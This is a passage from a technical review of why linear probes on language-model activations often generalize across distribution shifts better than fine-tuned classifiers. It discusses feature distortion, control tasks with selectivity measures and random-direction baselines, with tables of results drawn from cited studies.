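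The explanation also does not easily account for the largest gap in GENIES, the response-length shift. In the earlier toy model, instruction-following has strength c and length has strength s. The source input (1, 1) and the target input (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the head starts at zero, both the head and the source features stay proportional to (c, s) throughout fine-tuning. The target output is then a positive multiple of c² − s², as it is for the probe. Fine-tuning therefore changes the size of the output but not its sign, so the fine-tuned model picks the wrong response only where the probe does. In GENIES, however, LoRA relied on length far more than the probe did. The mechanism in the theorem does not produce this difference, though nonlinear layers or a random starting head could.

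### Image classifiers, and training the head first

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten distribution shifts in image classification. In one, the model is trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, it is trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. They also tried a remedy suggested by the theory, training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model.

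| Method | Average source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose designers had tried to replicate the source data closely. The training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the probe's lead. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point by target accuracy still left fine-tuning behind, at 61.3% compared with 67.1% for the probe.

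As the theory predicts, whether the probe beat fine-tuning depended on the quality of the features. On a shift between kinds of animal (from black bears to polar bears, for example), the probe won 82% to 78%. When the pretrained network was an older one with worse features, fine-tuning won 71% to 66%.

Direct measurements of the features support the theory less well. On the animal shift, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. In the theory's idealized case, target features wouldn't move at all. These distances also don't show whether the source and target features moved in compatible ways, which determines whether one head can work for both.

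Training the head first works in the two-number example because a head of 20/3 leaves no error, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features. With real, imperfect features, some error remains, but it should be smaller. On the animal shift, features moved less than a tenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. However, the proof covers only perfect features, and training the head first can reduce performance on the source. On the satellite images, it reached 51.8% on the source, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

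This result counts against the simplest capacity explanation. Head-first training updates the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning, so it can represent the same classifiers, yet its target accuracy is almost ten points higher. Its target accuracy is also higher than that of the probe, which can fit far less. The result is compatible with implicit regularization, since the starting head affects which of many solutions training reaches. Kumar and colleagues describe their analysis in those terms.

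There is less evidence that the remedy works for language. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA*, tried training the head first on models that answer questions about a passage. When the domain stayed the same, this raised the F1 score from 73.26 to 73.83 for one model and from 83.45 to 83.49 for another. Their main cross-domain comparison combines the remedy with added prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of the remedy alone. For a model trained on the industrial domain, the combination gained about as much on that domain (4.05 points) as on the two others (3.95 and 3.84). We would expect larger gains on the other two if it mainly prevented distortion.

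### A prediction about large and small methods

In the distortion explanation, as in the capacity explanation, probes generalize better because training is restricted, but the restriction is on how far training can change the features rather than on which labels it can fit. Like the concept explanation, the distortion explanation requires good features to exist beforehand, but they can be spread over many directions.

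This explanation makes the distinctive prediction that a method should transfer well if it preserves the features, even if it trains many weights, and badly if it disturbs them, even if it trains few. In the two-number example, fine-tuning changes the feature weights by (2, 0). This is a rank-one change, which the smallest possible LoRA could make, so a low rank doesn't by itself prevent distortion. Prompt-tuning did no better than chance in GENIES, which also fits the explanation because prompt-tuning trains few numbers but alters activations throughout the model. That result alone doesn't show that the altered activations caused the poor performance.

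### Reward models with regularized activations

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested the first half of the prediction. Their method, GRM (Generalizable Reward Model), keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward head. It trains the two together, with

loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

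where α is usually 0.01. In the default version, the second term rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred response. The activations therefore have to remain useful for producing text while the reward head learns from them.

They compared GRM with ordinary fine-tuning and with a small nonlinear probe on frozen activations, using a 2-billion-parameter model. GRM and ordinary fine-tuning both used LoRA. The targets were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which has human judgments of chatbot answers.

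| Training examples | Method | Source accuracy | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuning | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
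| 400,000 | Fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 examples, frozen features beat fine-tuning on one target and tied on the other. With 40,000 or more, fine-tuning won on both. Yang and colleagues say that having more trainable weights helps once there is enough data to fit them. The distortion theory suggests that a larger dataset also helps by covering more directions, so that fine-tuning updates more of the target features. Either way, the probe's advantage in this setting depended on a small training set, and the GENIES training sets were even smaller.

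GRM did best on every measure in the table. It trains as much of the model as ordinary fine-tuning does, so this result supports the prediction that a method can train many parameters and still transfer well. The result is weaker evidence that GRM did better because it preserved features, since the text-generation loss also teaches the model about preferred responses, and GRM improved on the source as well as the targets. GRM's default reward head is also larger than the ordinary fine-tuned model's. A version with a linear head removes this last difference, and it still beat ordinary fine-tuning on RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models. With 40,000 training examples, it raised the average score from 64.5 to 69.5 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 68.2 to 78.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

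### A penalty on changes to the activations

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, penalize the change in activations directly. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and minimizes

preference loss + λ × average squared distance between new and original activations

The distance is measured over the tokens of both responses, by default at the last layer. The setting is weak-to-strong training, where a small reward model labels the training data for a larger one. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the HelpSteer3 preference dataset for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was then tested on two other helpfulness datasets.

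This comparison includes other ways of restraining fine-tuning. L2-SP penalizes changes to the weights instead of the activations, and weight interpolation averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The figures are the larger model's gains over the small one, in percentage points.

| Method | Source | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, rank 16 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
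| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

All the restraints improved transfer, which fits any of the explanations. The two penalties on change helped more than halving the rank did, as the distortion explanation predicts. ANCHOR also had the largest gain on the source task, so its better transfer didn't come from learning that task less well.

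Other results are less favourable. When a Qwen model was trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR scored 2.61 points below its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, whereas ordinary training scored only 0.04 below. Changing the layer or the strength of the preservation penalty didn't remove the failure. In the Llama experiments, weakening the penalty from λ = 0.01 to 0.0001 consistently improved results.

Labels from a weak teacher also complicate the interpretation, since a restraint may help simply by stopping the larger model from copying the teacher's mistakes. Averaged over all the experiments, the target shortfall relative to a ceiling with correct labels was 6.37 points for ordinary training and 5.45 for ANCHOR. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 points of the first figure and 0.23 of the second to weak labels. The remaining 5.2 points or so persist even with correct labels. If distortion were the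 main cause of poor transfer, we would expect a penalty on it to recover more. Le and colleagues don't claim that changes in the activations are the sole cause.

### When the original features are poor

Preserving features can help only if they suit the task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this condition with 278 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Yang and Park first trained each model on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are, then fine-tuned it to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The source questions used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, and the target questions mixed the two groups.

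Most models learned the source task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89, but target accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the activations, source accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the models that still learned the task tended to be the ones that generalized. The others had apparently been fitting the source by reshaping their features. The penalty mostly stopped them from fitting the source, without making them generalize.

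In a separate experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Target accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities left target accuracy at 0.17, although the models could still fit the source. The correct and shuffled versions had the same number of trainable weights, so the difference came from the content of the features.

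Preservation had a smaller effect in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models. Yang and Park taught these models separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of them. In the 160-million-parameter model with the worst seed, penalizing changes to the activations raised accuracy from 0.222 to between 0.244 and 0.291. Training the same model to match the deep-layer activations of a model with a better seed raised accuracy to 0.403. In the 410-million-parameter models, the penalty alone beat ordinary fine-tuning in 12 of 18 settings.

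Kumar and colleagues expected the probe's advantage to grow as pretraining improved. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks after instruction tuning than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to longer pretraining making the model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Training a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this sensitivity could widen the probe's lead over fine-tuning, but their result covers only fine-tuned models.

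## Control tasks: can the probe learn labels that mean nothing?

To test the capacity explanation's prediction about random labels, we need to measure how much a method can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to do this for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, though for a different purpose. Researchers were using probes to find out what language models represent, but a probe that can learn almost anything will score well whether or not the model represents the property.

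### Random tags for words

Their main task is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The correct tag depends on context. "Run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run".

Hewitt and Liang build the control task by randomly assigning one tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and using that tag wherever the word appears. If "run" gets the adjective tag, every occurrence of "run" is labeled an adjective. They sample tags according to their frequencies in the real task, so guessing common tags helps about equally in both tasks.

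Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its activation and storing that word's tag. The test uses new sentences, so memorizing whole training sentences doesn't help. For words that never appeared in training, the probe has to guess. If 95% of the words in the test sentences also appeared in training, and guesses are right 10% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 95.5%.

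Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real tags even though it is bad at memorizing arbitrary ones.

Their other task is to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. In "dogs chase cats", for example, "cats" depends on "chase". In the control version, a random draw for each distinct word decides whether it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

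### Similar accuracy, different capacity

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 39,832 sentences. They compared a linear probe with small networks with one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. The table gives the tagging results in percent. Dropout here sets a random 40% of a probe's inputs to zero at each training step.

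| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
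| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, the linear probe and the network with one hidden layer differ by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by more than 21 points on the random ones. This supports the premise that fine-tuning can fit more, since fine-tuning the later layers acts like a large nonlinear probe. But the linear probe can also memorize a lot, as it got 71% of the random tags right.

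The results also show that a probe with fewer weights can have more capacity. For an activation of d numbers, the default linear probe has 45d weights, while a network with ten hidden units has 10d + 450. For ELMo, where d is 1,024, the network has less than a quarter as many weights as the linear probe, yet it learned 80.6% of the random tags and the linear probe learned 71.2%.

On the dependency task, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their two activations through a matrix. It reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, so its selectivity was only 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default, but its table shows that this is the figure with dropout.) The network with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control's random attachments (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Selectivity therefore depends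 on the task as well as the probe, and a simple probe is not always very selective.

### Which restrictions reduce memorization

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting the probes. The most effective for tagging was limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix, or the number of hidden units in a network, to 10. As the table shows, this lowered accuracy on the real tags by at most 0.2 points.

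Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also made tagging probes more selective, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. But it greatly reduced accuracy on the real dependency task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased selectivity when set to the right strength, especially on the dependency task. There it raised the one-layer network's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

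Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time, but it mostly failed to make probes more selective. It slightly reduced the selectivity of the tagging networks. It did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 this probe reached with the weight decay Hewitt and Liang chose for it.

Early stopping had little effect on tagging but made the nonlinear dependency probes more selective. The earliest stop was after 1,500 steps, less than one pass through the training data. The earlier theory of early stopping doesn't strictly apply here, because these probes used a different loss and the Adam optimizer.

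Hewitt and Liang also point out that reducing the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual aim of regularization, is not enough to make a probe selective. A probe that has memorized a tag for "run" will also tag "run" correctly in new sentences, so such memorization needn't create a gap.

### The larger probe's mistakes

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer networks and inspected their mistakes by hand to see whether selective probes make different errors. The networks were better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns, but the linear probes did substantially better on singular proper nouns, which the networks often labelled as plural. For example, the networks tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although it counts as singular because it is part of a company's name.

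Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the networks detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them. If so, the larger probe made errors by combining features in a way that doesn't match the real category, much as the fine-tuned network did in the earlier example with tone and type of instruction.

The parallel isn't exact, because a linear probe could also combine these cues by adding a score for each. The networks were at most more likely to combine them. The evidence is also a pattern the researchers noticed by eye, on sentences from the same source as the training data.

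### The objection that control accuracy depends on the model

The case for control tasks depends on the assumption that random labels can't be in the activations, so any success on them must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 small. They gave each distinct word a random tag, then trained two ordinary probes and a prefix to predict it. The prefix is a series of artificial tokens that steers the model towards outputting the tag next. They then repeated the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with its weights reset to random values.

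| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the activations changed, whereas it should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe. With the trained prefix, it dropped almost to 6.6%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

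Hewitt and Liang's own results support the same conclusion. When they moved the linear probe from ELMo's first layer to its second, selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, although accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.6 points. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports more extreme cases from the Pythia models. Selectivity was negative for two measures of sentence structure, because word identity was easier to read from the activations than the structure was. In another set of tasks, the training and test data shared no word sequences, so the control probe did worse than a constant prediction and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. Selectivity therefore also depends on how researchers split the data.

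An alternative criterion compares how much information about the label the activations hold before and after some function processes them. It doesn't avoid the problem, because later work found it almost equivalent to control tasks, both in theory and in experiments, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*.

The objection is serious for anyone who uses selectivity to compare layers or models. It matters less for comparing a probe with a fine-tuned classifier, because both start from the same model. For that comparison, we need to know which labels each method can fit given that model's activations, and control accuracy measures this directly.

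Li and colleagues suggest that the trained prefix may act like an adapter, a small trainable module inside the network, because it changes how the model processes the text. Of the three methods, it is the closest to fine-tuning, and it memorized far more random tags than logistic regression did. The capacity explanation predicts both this result and the poor transfer of prompt-tuning, a similar method, in GENIES. But Li and colleagues didn't measure transfer, and their logistic probe used only the last layer, which may partly explain its low score.

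### Shuffling labels within positions

In more recent studies, researchers adapt the control to whichever cue they suspect the probe is using. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied single activations from the written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation positive if copying it made the immediate answer correct, and trained linear probes to predict the label. Across 25 tasks, the probes' average AUROC on new questions was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

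Activations from early in the reasoning are positive more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among all activations at the same position. If 40% of the activations at position ten were positive before the shuffle, 40% were positive afterwards, but chosen at random. A probe can predict the shuffled labels only from the share of positives at each position.

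Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, so mean selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263. In a second control, closer to Hewitt and Liang's, every position had one fixed random label, and selectivity was 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen.

The within-position control measures how much of a probe's score one particular cue could explain, whereas the original control measures how many arbitrary labels the probe can memorize. This makes the within-position control more useful for studying distribution overfitting, though it covers only cues that the researchers have thought of.

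### A selective probe can still follow the wrong cue

In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list control tasks first among their standards for probing. They take high selectivity to mean that the activations "genuinely" encode the target property, but they also warn that probes may detect features that merely correlate with it.

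That warning matters when the data change. In the two-number example, every good source response is short. If the control task gives each topic a random yes-or-no label, a probe that reads only length scores 100% on the real source task and 50% on the control, because length is unrelated to the random labels. Its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible when guessing gives 50%. A probe that reads only instruction-following has the same selectivity, but it is the only one of the two that works on the target data.

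Selectivity can't distinguish them because the control task measures the ability to learn many arbitrary associations, whereas the length probe needs only one simple cue. Hewitt and Liang didn't design selectivity for this purpose. Hewitt's explainer, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, frames the question as whether a probe generalizes to held-out examples, not to a different kind of data.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the tasks it hadn't trained on, where average AUROC fell to 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. On Llama, the probe for counting objects had the third-highest within-position selectivity of the 25, at 0.346, but it was among the three that transferred worst to other tasks. The probe clearly used more than position, but much of what it used was specific to a few tasks.

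They also applied the control to transfer, testing the probes trained on shuffled labels on other tasks' shuffled labels. Those probes had AUROCs of only 0.518 and 0.507, which left selectivities of 0.145 and 0.123, about half the values within a task. So some of the signal did transfer, and position doesn't explain it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing selectivity with transfer, but it includes no fine-tuned classifiers.

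A control for source-wide cues has to test for those cues directly. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark. When the classes come from different sets of texts, it requires both a control task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets.

Noël ran checks of both kinds on evaluation awareness. The standard test set has 400 prompts, in which the "test" prompts are multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary" ones are requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. He then took a published difference-in-means direction, built from 204 pairs of prompts, and made its labels meaningless by reversing random pairs:

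d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in a pair, and a coin flip sets sᵢ to +1 or −1. The published score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, directions with meaningless labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while meaningless labels gave 0.203 in one format and 0.220 in the other.

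Noël's design is more informative about transfer than a standard control task because he randomized the labels used to build the direction but kept the real labels on the test set. It shows how high a transfer score can be when the training labels carry no information. Here the score was high partly because the method picks the best layer and ignores the direction's sign.

In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) test probes on examples chosen to be harder than the training examples, instead of using random labels. They want to find out whether the probes decode linguistic knowledge or use shallow features. This test measures transfer directly, but it doesn't explain why one method transfers better than another.

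### A control for probes and fine-tuned classifiers

To test the capacity explanation, researchers would have to give both methods the same meaningless labels. A common control, shuffling labels separately for every example, can reveal an error in the procedure but can't measure capacity, because no method can beat chance on new examples whose labels are random. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a three-way task were right 33.2% of the time on test examples, but a probe that had memorized every training label would have done no better.

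Accuracy on the shuffled training examples themselves would measure memorization, but with a dataset the size of those in GENIES it might not separate the methods. By Cover's count, a linear probe on LLaMA-30B can already fit any labelling of 650 examples. For LoRA, *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that a rank-r correction to a d by k matrix can't fit every labelling once the number of examples is far above

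r(d + k − r)

For a rank-1 correction to a single 6,656 by 6,656 matrix, this comes to 13,311, about 20 times the size of the dataset. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that even the smallest LoRA could memorize all 650 labels, though it doesn't guarantee it either. The paper recommends reading the bound only qualitatively for classification.

A better control would randomize labels by topic, as Hewitt and Liang did by word. Suppose that the source data cover 65 topics with ten examples each. There are two ways to assign the labels:

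- A coin flip gives each topic one label, which applies to all its examples. The classifier has to recognize the topic and remember its label.
- A coin flip decides for each topic whether to keep the real labels or reverse them. The classifier has to recognize the topic, judge the response and combine the two.

Both versions test the probe on new examples about the same topics. A linear probe may do well on the first version, because a model's activations probably make the topic easy to read. It can't learn the second unless the activations already contain the combination of topic and quality, for the same reason it couldn't use the product of tone and type of instruction. The second version is more relevant here, because combined cues are the kind the capacity explanation can account for.

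Researchers could then train probes and fine-tuned classifiers with different penalties, ranks and numbers of steps, using both the real and the random labels for each setting. Plotting selectivity against target accuracy, for settings with similar source accuracy, would test the capacity explanation. If capacity explains the difference, target accuracy should rise with selectivity, and both kinds of classifier should lie on the same curve. If probes still do better than fine-tuned classifiers of equal selectivity, something else must contribute. A rising curve among probes alone would be ambiguous, since stronger penalties also turn a probe towards difference-in-means.

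No study seems to have done this. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a test on scenario types left out of training, but only for probes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark one fixed random answer, again only for a probe.

Some evidence suggests that methods able to memorize more don't necessarily generalize worse. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models that had memorized wrong labels in their training data still gave correct answers on new examples. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) studies networks, including image classifiers, that have memorized partly shuffled labels. These networks usually become worse at predicting the true labels, but their activations can still support better predictions. Using a linear probe to transfer this ability back into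 the network improved its generalization in many cases. Memorization had therefore not removed the useful features from the activations, which is closer to what the distortion explanation describes. Neither paper tests generalization to a different kind of data.

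## Random baselines: how much would any direction or any network give?

Unlike a control task, which randomizes the labels and keeps the model, a random baseline uses the real labels with a random direction or network. If the random substitute scores as well as the original, the part it replaced can't explain the score.

Researchers can do this in three ways:

- They can draw a direction at random in a trained model's activations and use it as a probe. The labels determine at most its sign, so the test shows whether searching for a direction achieved anything.
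- They can multiply the activations by a random matrix that shortens them, then train a probe on the result. This lowers the probe's capacity but leaves most of what the model learned in place.
- They can train a probe on a network with random weights. A probe on a network of the same width has as many weights as before, but the network contains no learned features for it to read.

Random projections mainly test the role of capacity, while untrained networks mainly test the role of learned concepts. Results from random directions are harder to interpret, because these directions can fit almost nothing but their outputs still depend on what the trained model represents.

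### Directions that nobody trained

The clearest demonstration comes from an online post that re-examined CCS, a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels. CCS starts from random weights, and on some easy datasets these weights, used as probes without any training, were right 75% of the time on average.

The scoring raised their accuracy slightly. CCS can't distinguish a direction from its reverse, so the standard evaluation flips all the answers whenever accuracy is below 50%, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. For a direction unrelated to the labels, flipping would raise expected accuracy on n examples by only about 0.4/√n, or 4 points for 100 examples, so most of the 25 points above chance must come from something else.

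To see what it could be, let δ be the difference between the class means and W the within-class covariance. For a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, the gap between the average scores of the two classes is typically |δ|/√d. The scores within a class have a standard deviation of about √(tr(W)/d). When we divide one by the other, d cancels:

typical separation = |δ|/√tr(W)

The width of the activations therefore doesn't matter. What matters is r, the share of the activations' total variance that comes from the difference between the classes. With equal classes and normally distributed noise, choosing the better sign for each direction gives an average AUROC of

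1/2 + arctan(√(2r/(1 − r)))/π

| Share of variance due to the label | Average AUROC, signs as drawn | Average AUROC, better sign chosen | AUROC that one direction in 100 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |

These figures assume that the within-class variance is spread over many directions, so they are only a rough guide for models with a low effective dimension. Under the same assumption, an average accuracy of 75% requires the label to account for about half of the variance. That would be an extremely large share for ordinary text, but CCS compares two versions of the same text that differ only in the answer. The comparison cancels most of the topic and style, and whether the answer is right may account for a large part of the remaining variance.

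Mass mean shift in GENIES also compares pairs of responses, so random directions might have done better than chance there too. But the study's "Random" row is almost certainly not a test of random directions.

In a reply to the post, a developer of CCS noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts errors by a factor of five. He also doubted that random directions do so well for most models and datasets. The table supports his doubt, because a label that accounts for 1% of the variance gives random directions an AUROC of only 0.54, although a trained probe could detect it almost perfectly.

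### Signs and averages

Two studies of the same activations can report very different random baselines. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. The average over many draws is therefore 0.5 whatever the model represents, as in the second column of the table, so an average near 0.5 doesn't show that random directions carry no information about the label.

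Random directions score 0.5 on average if their signs stay as drawn. Noël's scoring ignored the sign and took the best layer, which helps explain how his directions with meaningless labels could rival the published ones for evaluation awareness. Choosing the sign turns every 0.3 into a 0.7, and choosing the best of several layers raises the score again. A fair baseline has to allow the same choices of sign and layer for random directions as for the trained probe.

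Noël built his random directions from real activations, so unlike directions drawn uniformly, they tended to lie along directions in which the prompts differed a lot. Difference-in-means and logistic regression also build their directions from activations, so Noël's random directions are the closer comparison for a trained probe.

### Twenty directions that all work

If random directions do well, a trained probe's direction is probably one of many good ones. The post on CCS looked for other good directions by running the method repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds when the probes were trained on all the datasets together. For UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

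Removing the difference between the class means had a much larger effect, with both CCS and supervised probes falling to about 50%. The two results are compatible, because 20 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.22 with δ (20 × 0.22² is about 1). Each would be mostly perpendicular to δ but still have a component along it.

At least for these models and datasets, this favours the weaker form of the concept explanation, in which the model computes something general about truth but no single direction is special. In the replies, CCS's developer suggested that the 20 directions might sort the examples roughly the same way, in which case he would treat them as equivalent.

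### Random directions when the data change

The tests so far use source and target data of the same kind. When the two differ in kind, the average can be misleading even if the source labels determine the sign of each direction.

In the two-number example, nearly every random direction classifies the source perfectly once we choose its sign. In the target, where the good responses are the long ones, half of those directions have 100% accuracy and the rest have 0%, so the average of 50% does not describe any individual direction.

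More generally, let θ be the angle between δ in the source and δ in the target. If we choose a random direction's sign on the source, the probability that it also has the right sign on the target is

1 − θ/180°

If a random direction ranks the source examples correctly, its chance of also ranking the target examples correctly depends on the angle between the source and target class differences. The chance is 100% when the two differences line up, 67% at 60°, and 50% at 90°. Beyond 90°, such a direction is more likely to rank the target examples backwards.

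Mallen and colleagues ran a baseline of this kind on their quirky models, which make systematic errors when "Bob" is in the prompt. They drew ten million random probes and fit only each probe's sign, using easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt. They then tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt and reported quantiles of the AUROCs, which show how widely the probes varied, as an average would not.

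The probes weren't selected for accuracy, so the baseline shows how well a typical random direction does, not the best of ten million. In the earlier approximation, when a label accounts for 1% of the variance, random directions have an average AUROC of 0.54, but the best of ten million would reach about 0.78.

Some of the random directions transferred well to Bob's prompts. The angle formula suggests that random directions transfer reliably only if the model separates true from false in a similar way in both kinds of prompt, and that the AUROC is high only if that separation makes up a large part of the variance. Good transfer by random directions is therefore evidence that the model has a prominent, shared representation, rather than evidence for the capacity explanation, even though a random direction can fit only two labellings of the data, one the reverse of the other. It does weaken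 the narrower claim that training the probe is what located this representation.

Narrow fine-tuning may also have made correctness account for much more of the variance in the quirky models than in an ordinary model.

The random baseline also affects how we should read the share of the gap that a probe recovers. With the average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, a random direction with an AUROC of 0.60 on Bob's hard questions would recover about a fifth of the gap, even though only its sign was learned. To judge how much the probe's training contributed, we should compare its AUROC with the random quantiles for the same dataset.

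One successful transfer is weak evidence. In the two-number example, a random direction succeeds half the time, and a trained probe could succeed by the same luck. The chance of succeeding by luck on ten independent shifts of that kind is only 1 in 1,024, which is a reason to prefer tests with many shifts, provided they don't all vary the same cue.

Random directions also show that low capacity isn't enough to make a probe transfer. No trained probe can fit fewer labellings than a random direction, yet in the two-number example a random direction is as likely to track length as instruction-following.

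### Shortening the activations at random

A random projection separates capacity from learned features more cleanly. Suppose we use a random matrix to reduce each activation from 6,656 numbers to 325. Before the projection, a linear probe could fit any labelling of 650 examples. By Cover's count, it can now fit only half of the possible labellings. If the projection leaves 65 numbers, the probe can fit almost none.

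The projection changes the arrangement of the activations much less. If the matrix entries are independent normal variables, projecting to k dimensions typically changes the squared distance between two activations by a fraction of about √(2/k), which is 8% for 325 dimensions and 18% for 65.

If the probe transfers because it can fit less, its target accuracy should rise as k falls, even as its source accuracy drops. If it transfers because of what the model represents, target accuracy should stay about the same until the projection is too coarse to preserve the concept. The test would be most informative for logistic and minimum-norm probes, which can otherwise fit any labels. Difference-in-means barely changes under a random projection, because the projection approximately preserves the dot products δ · h that determine its scores.

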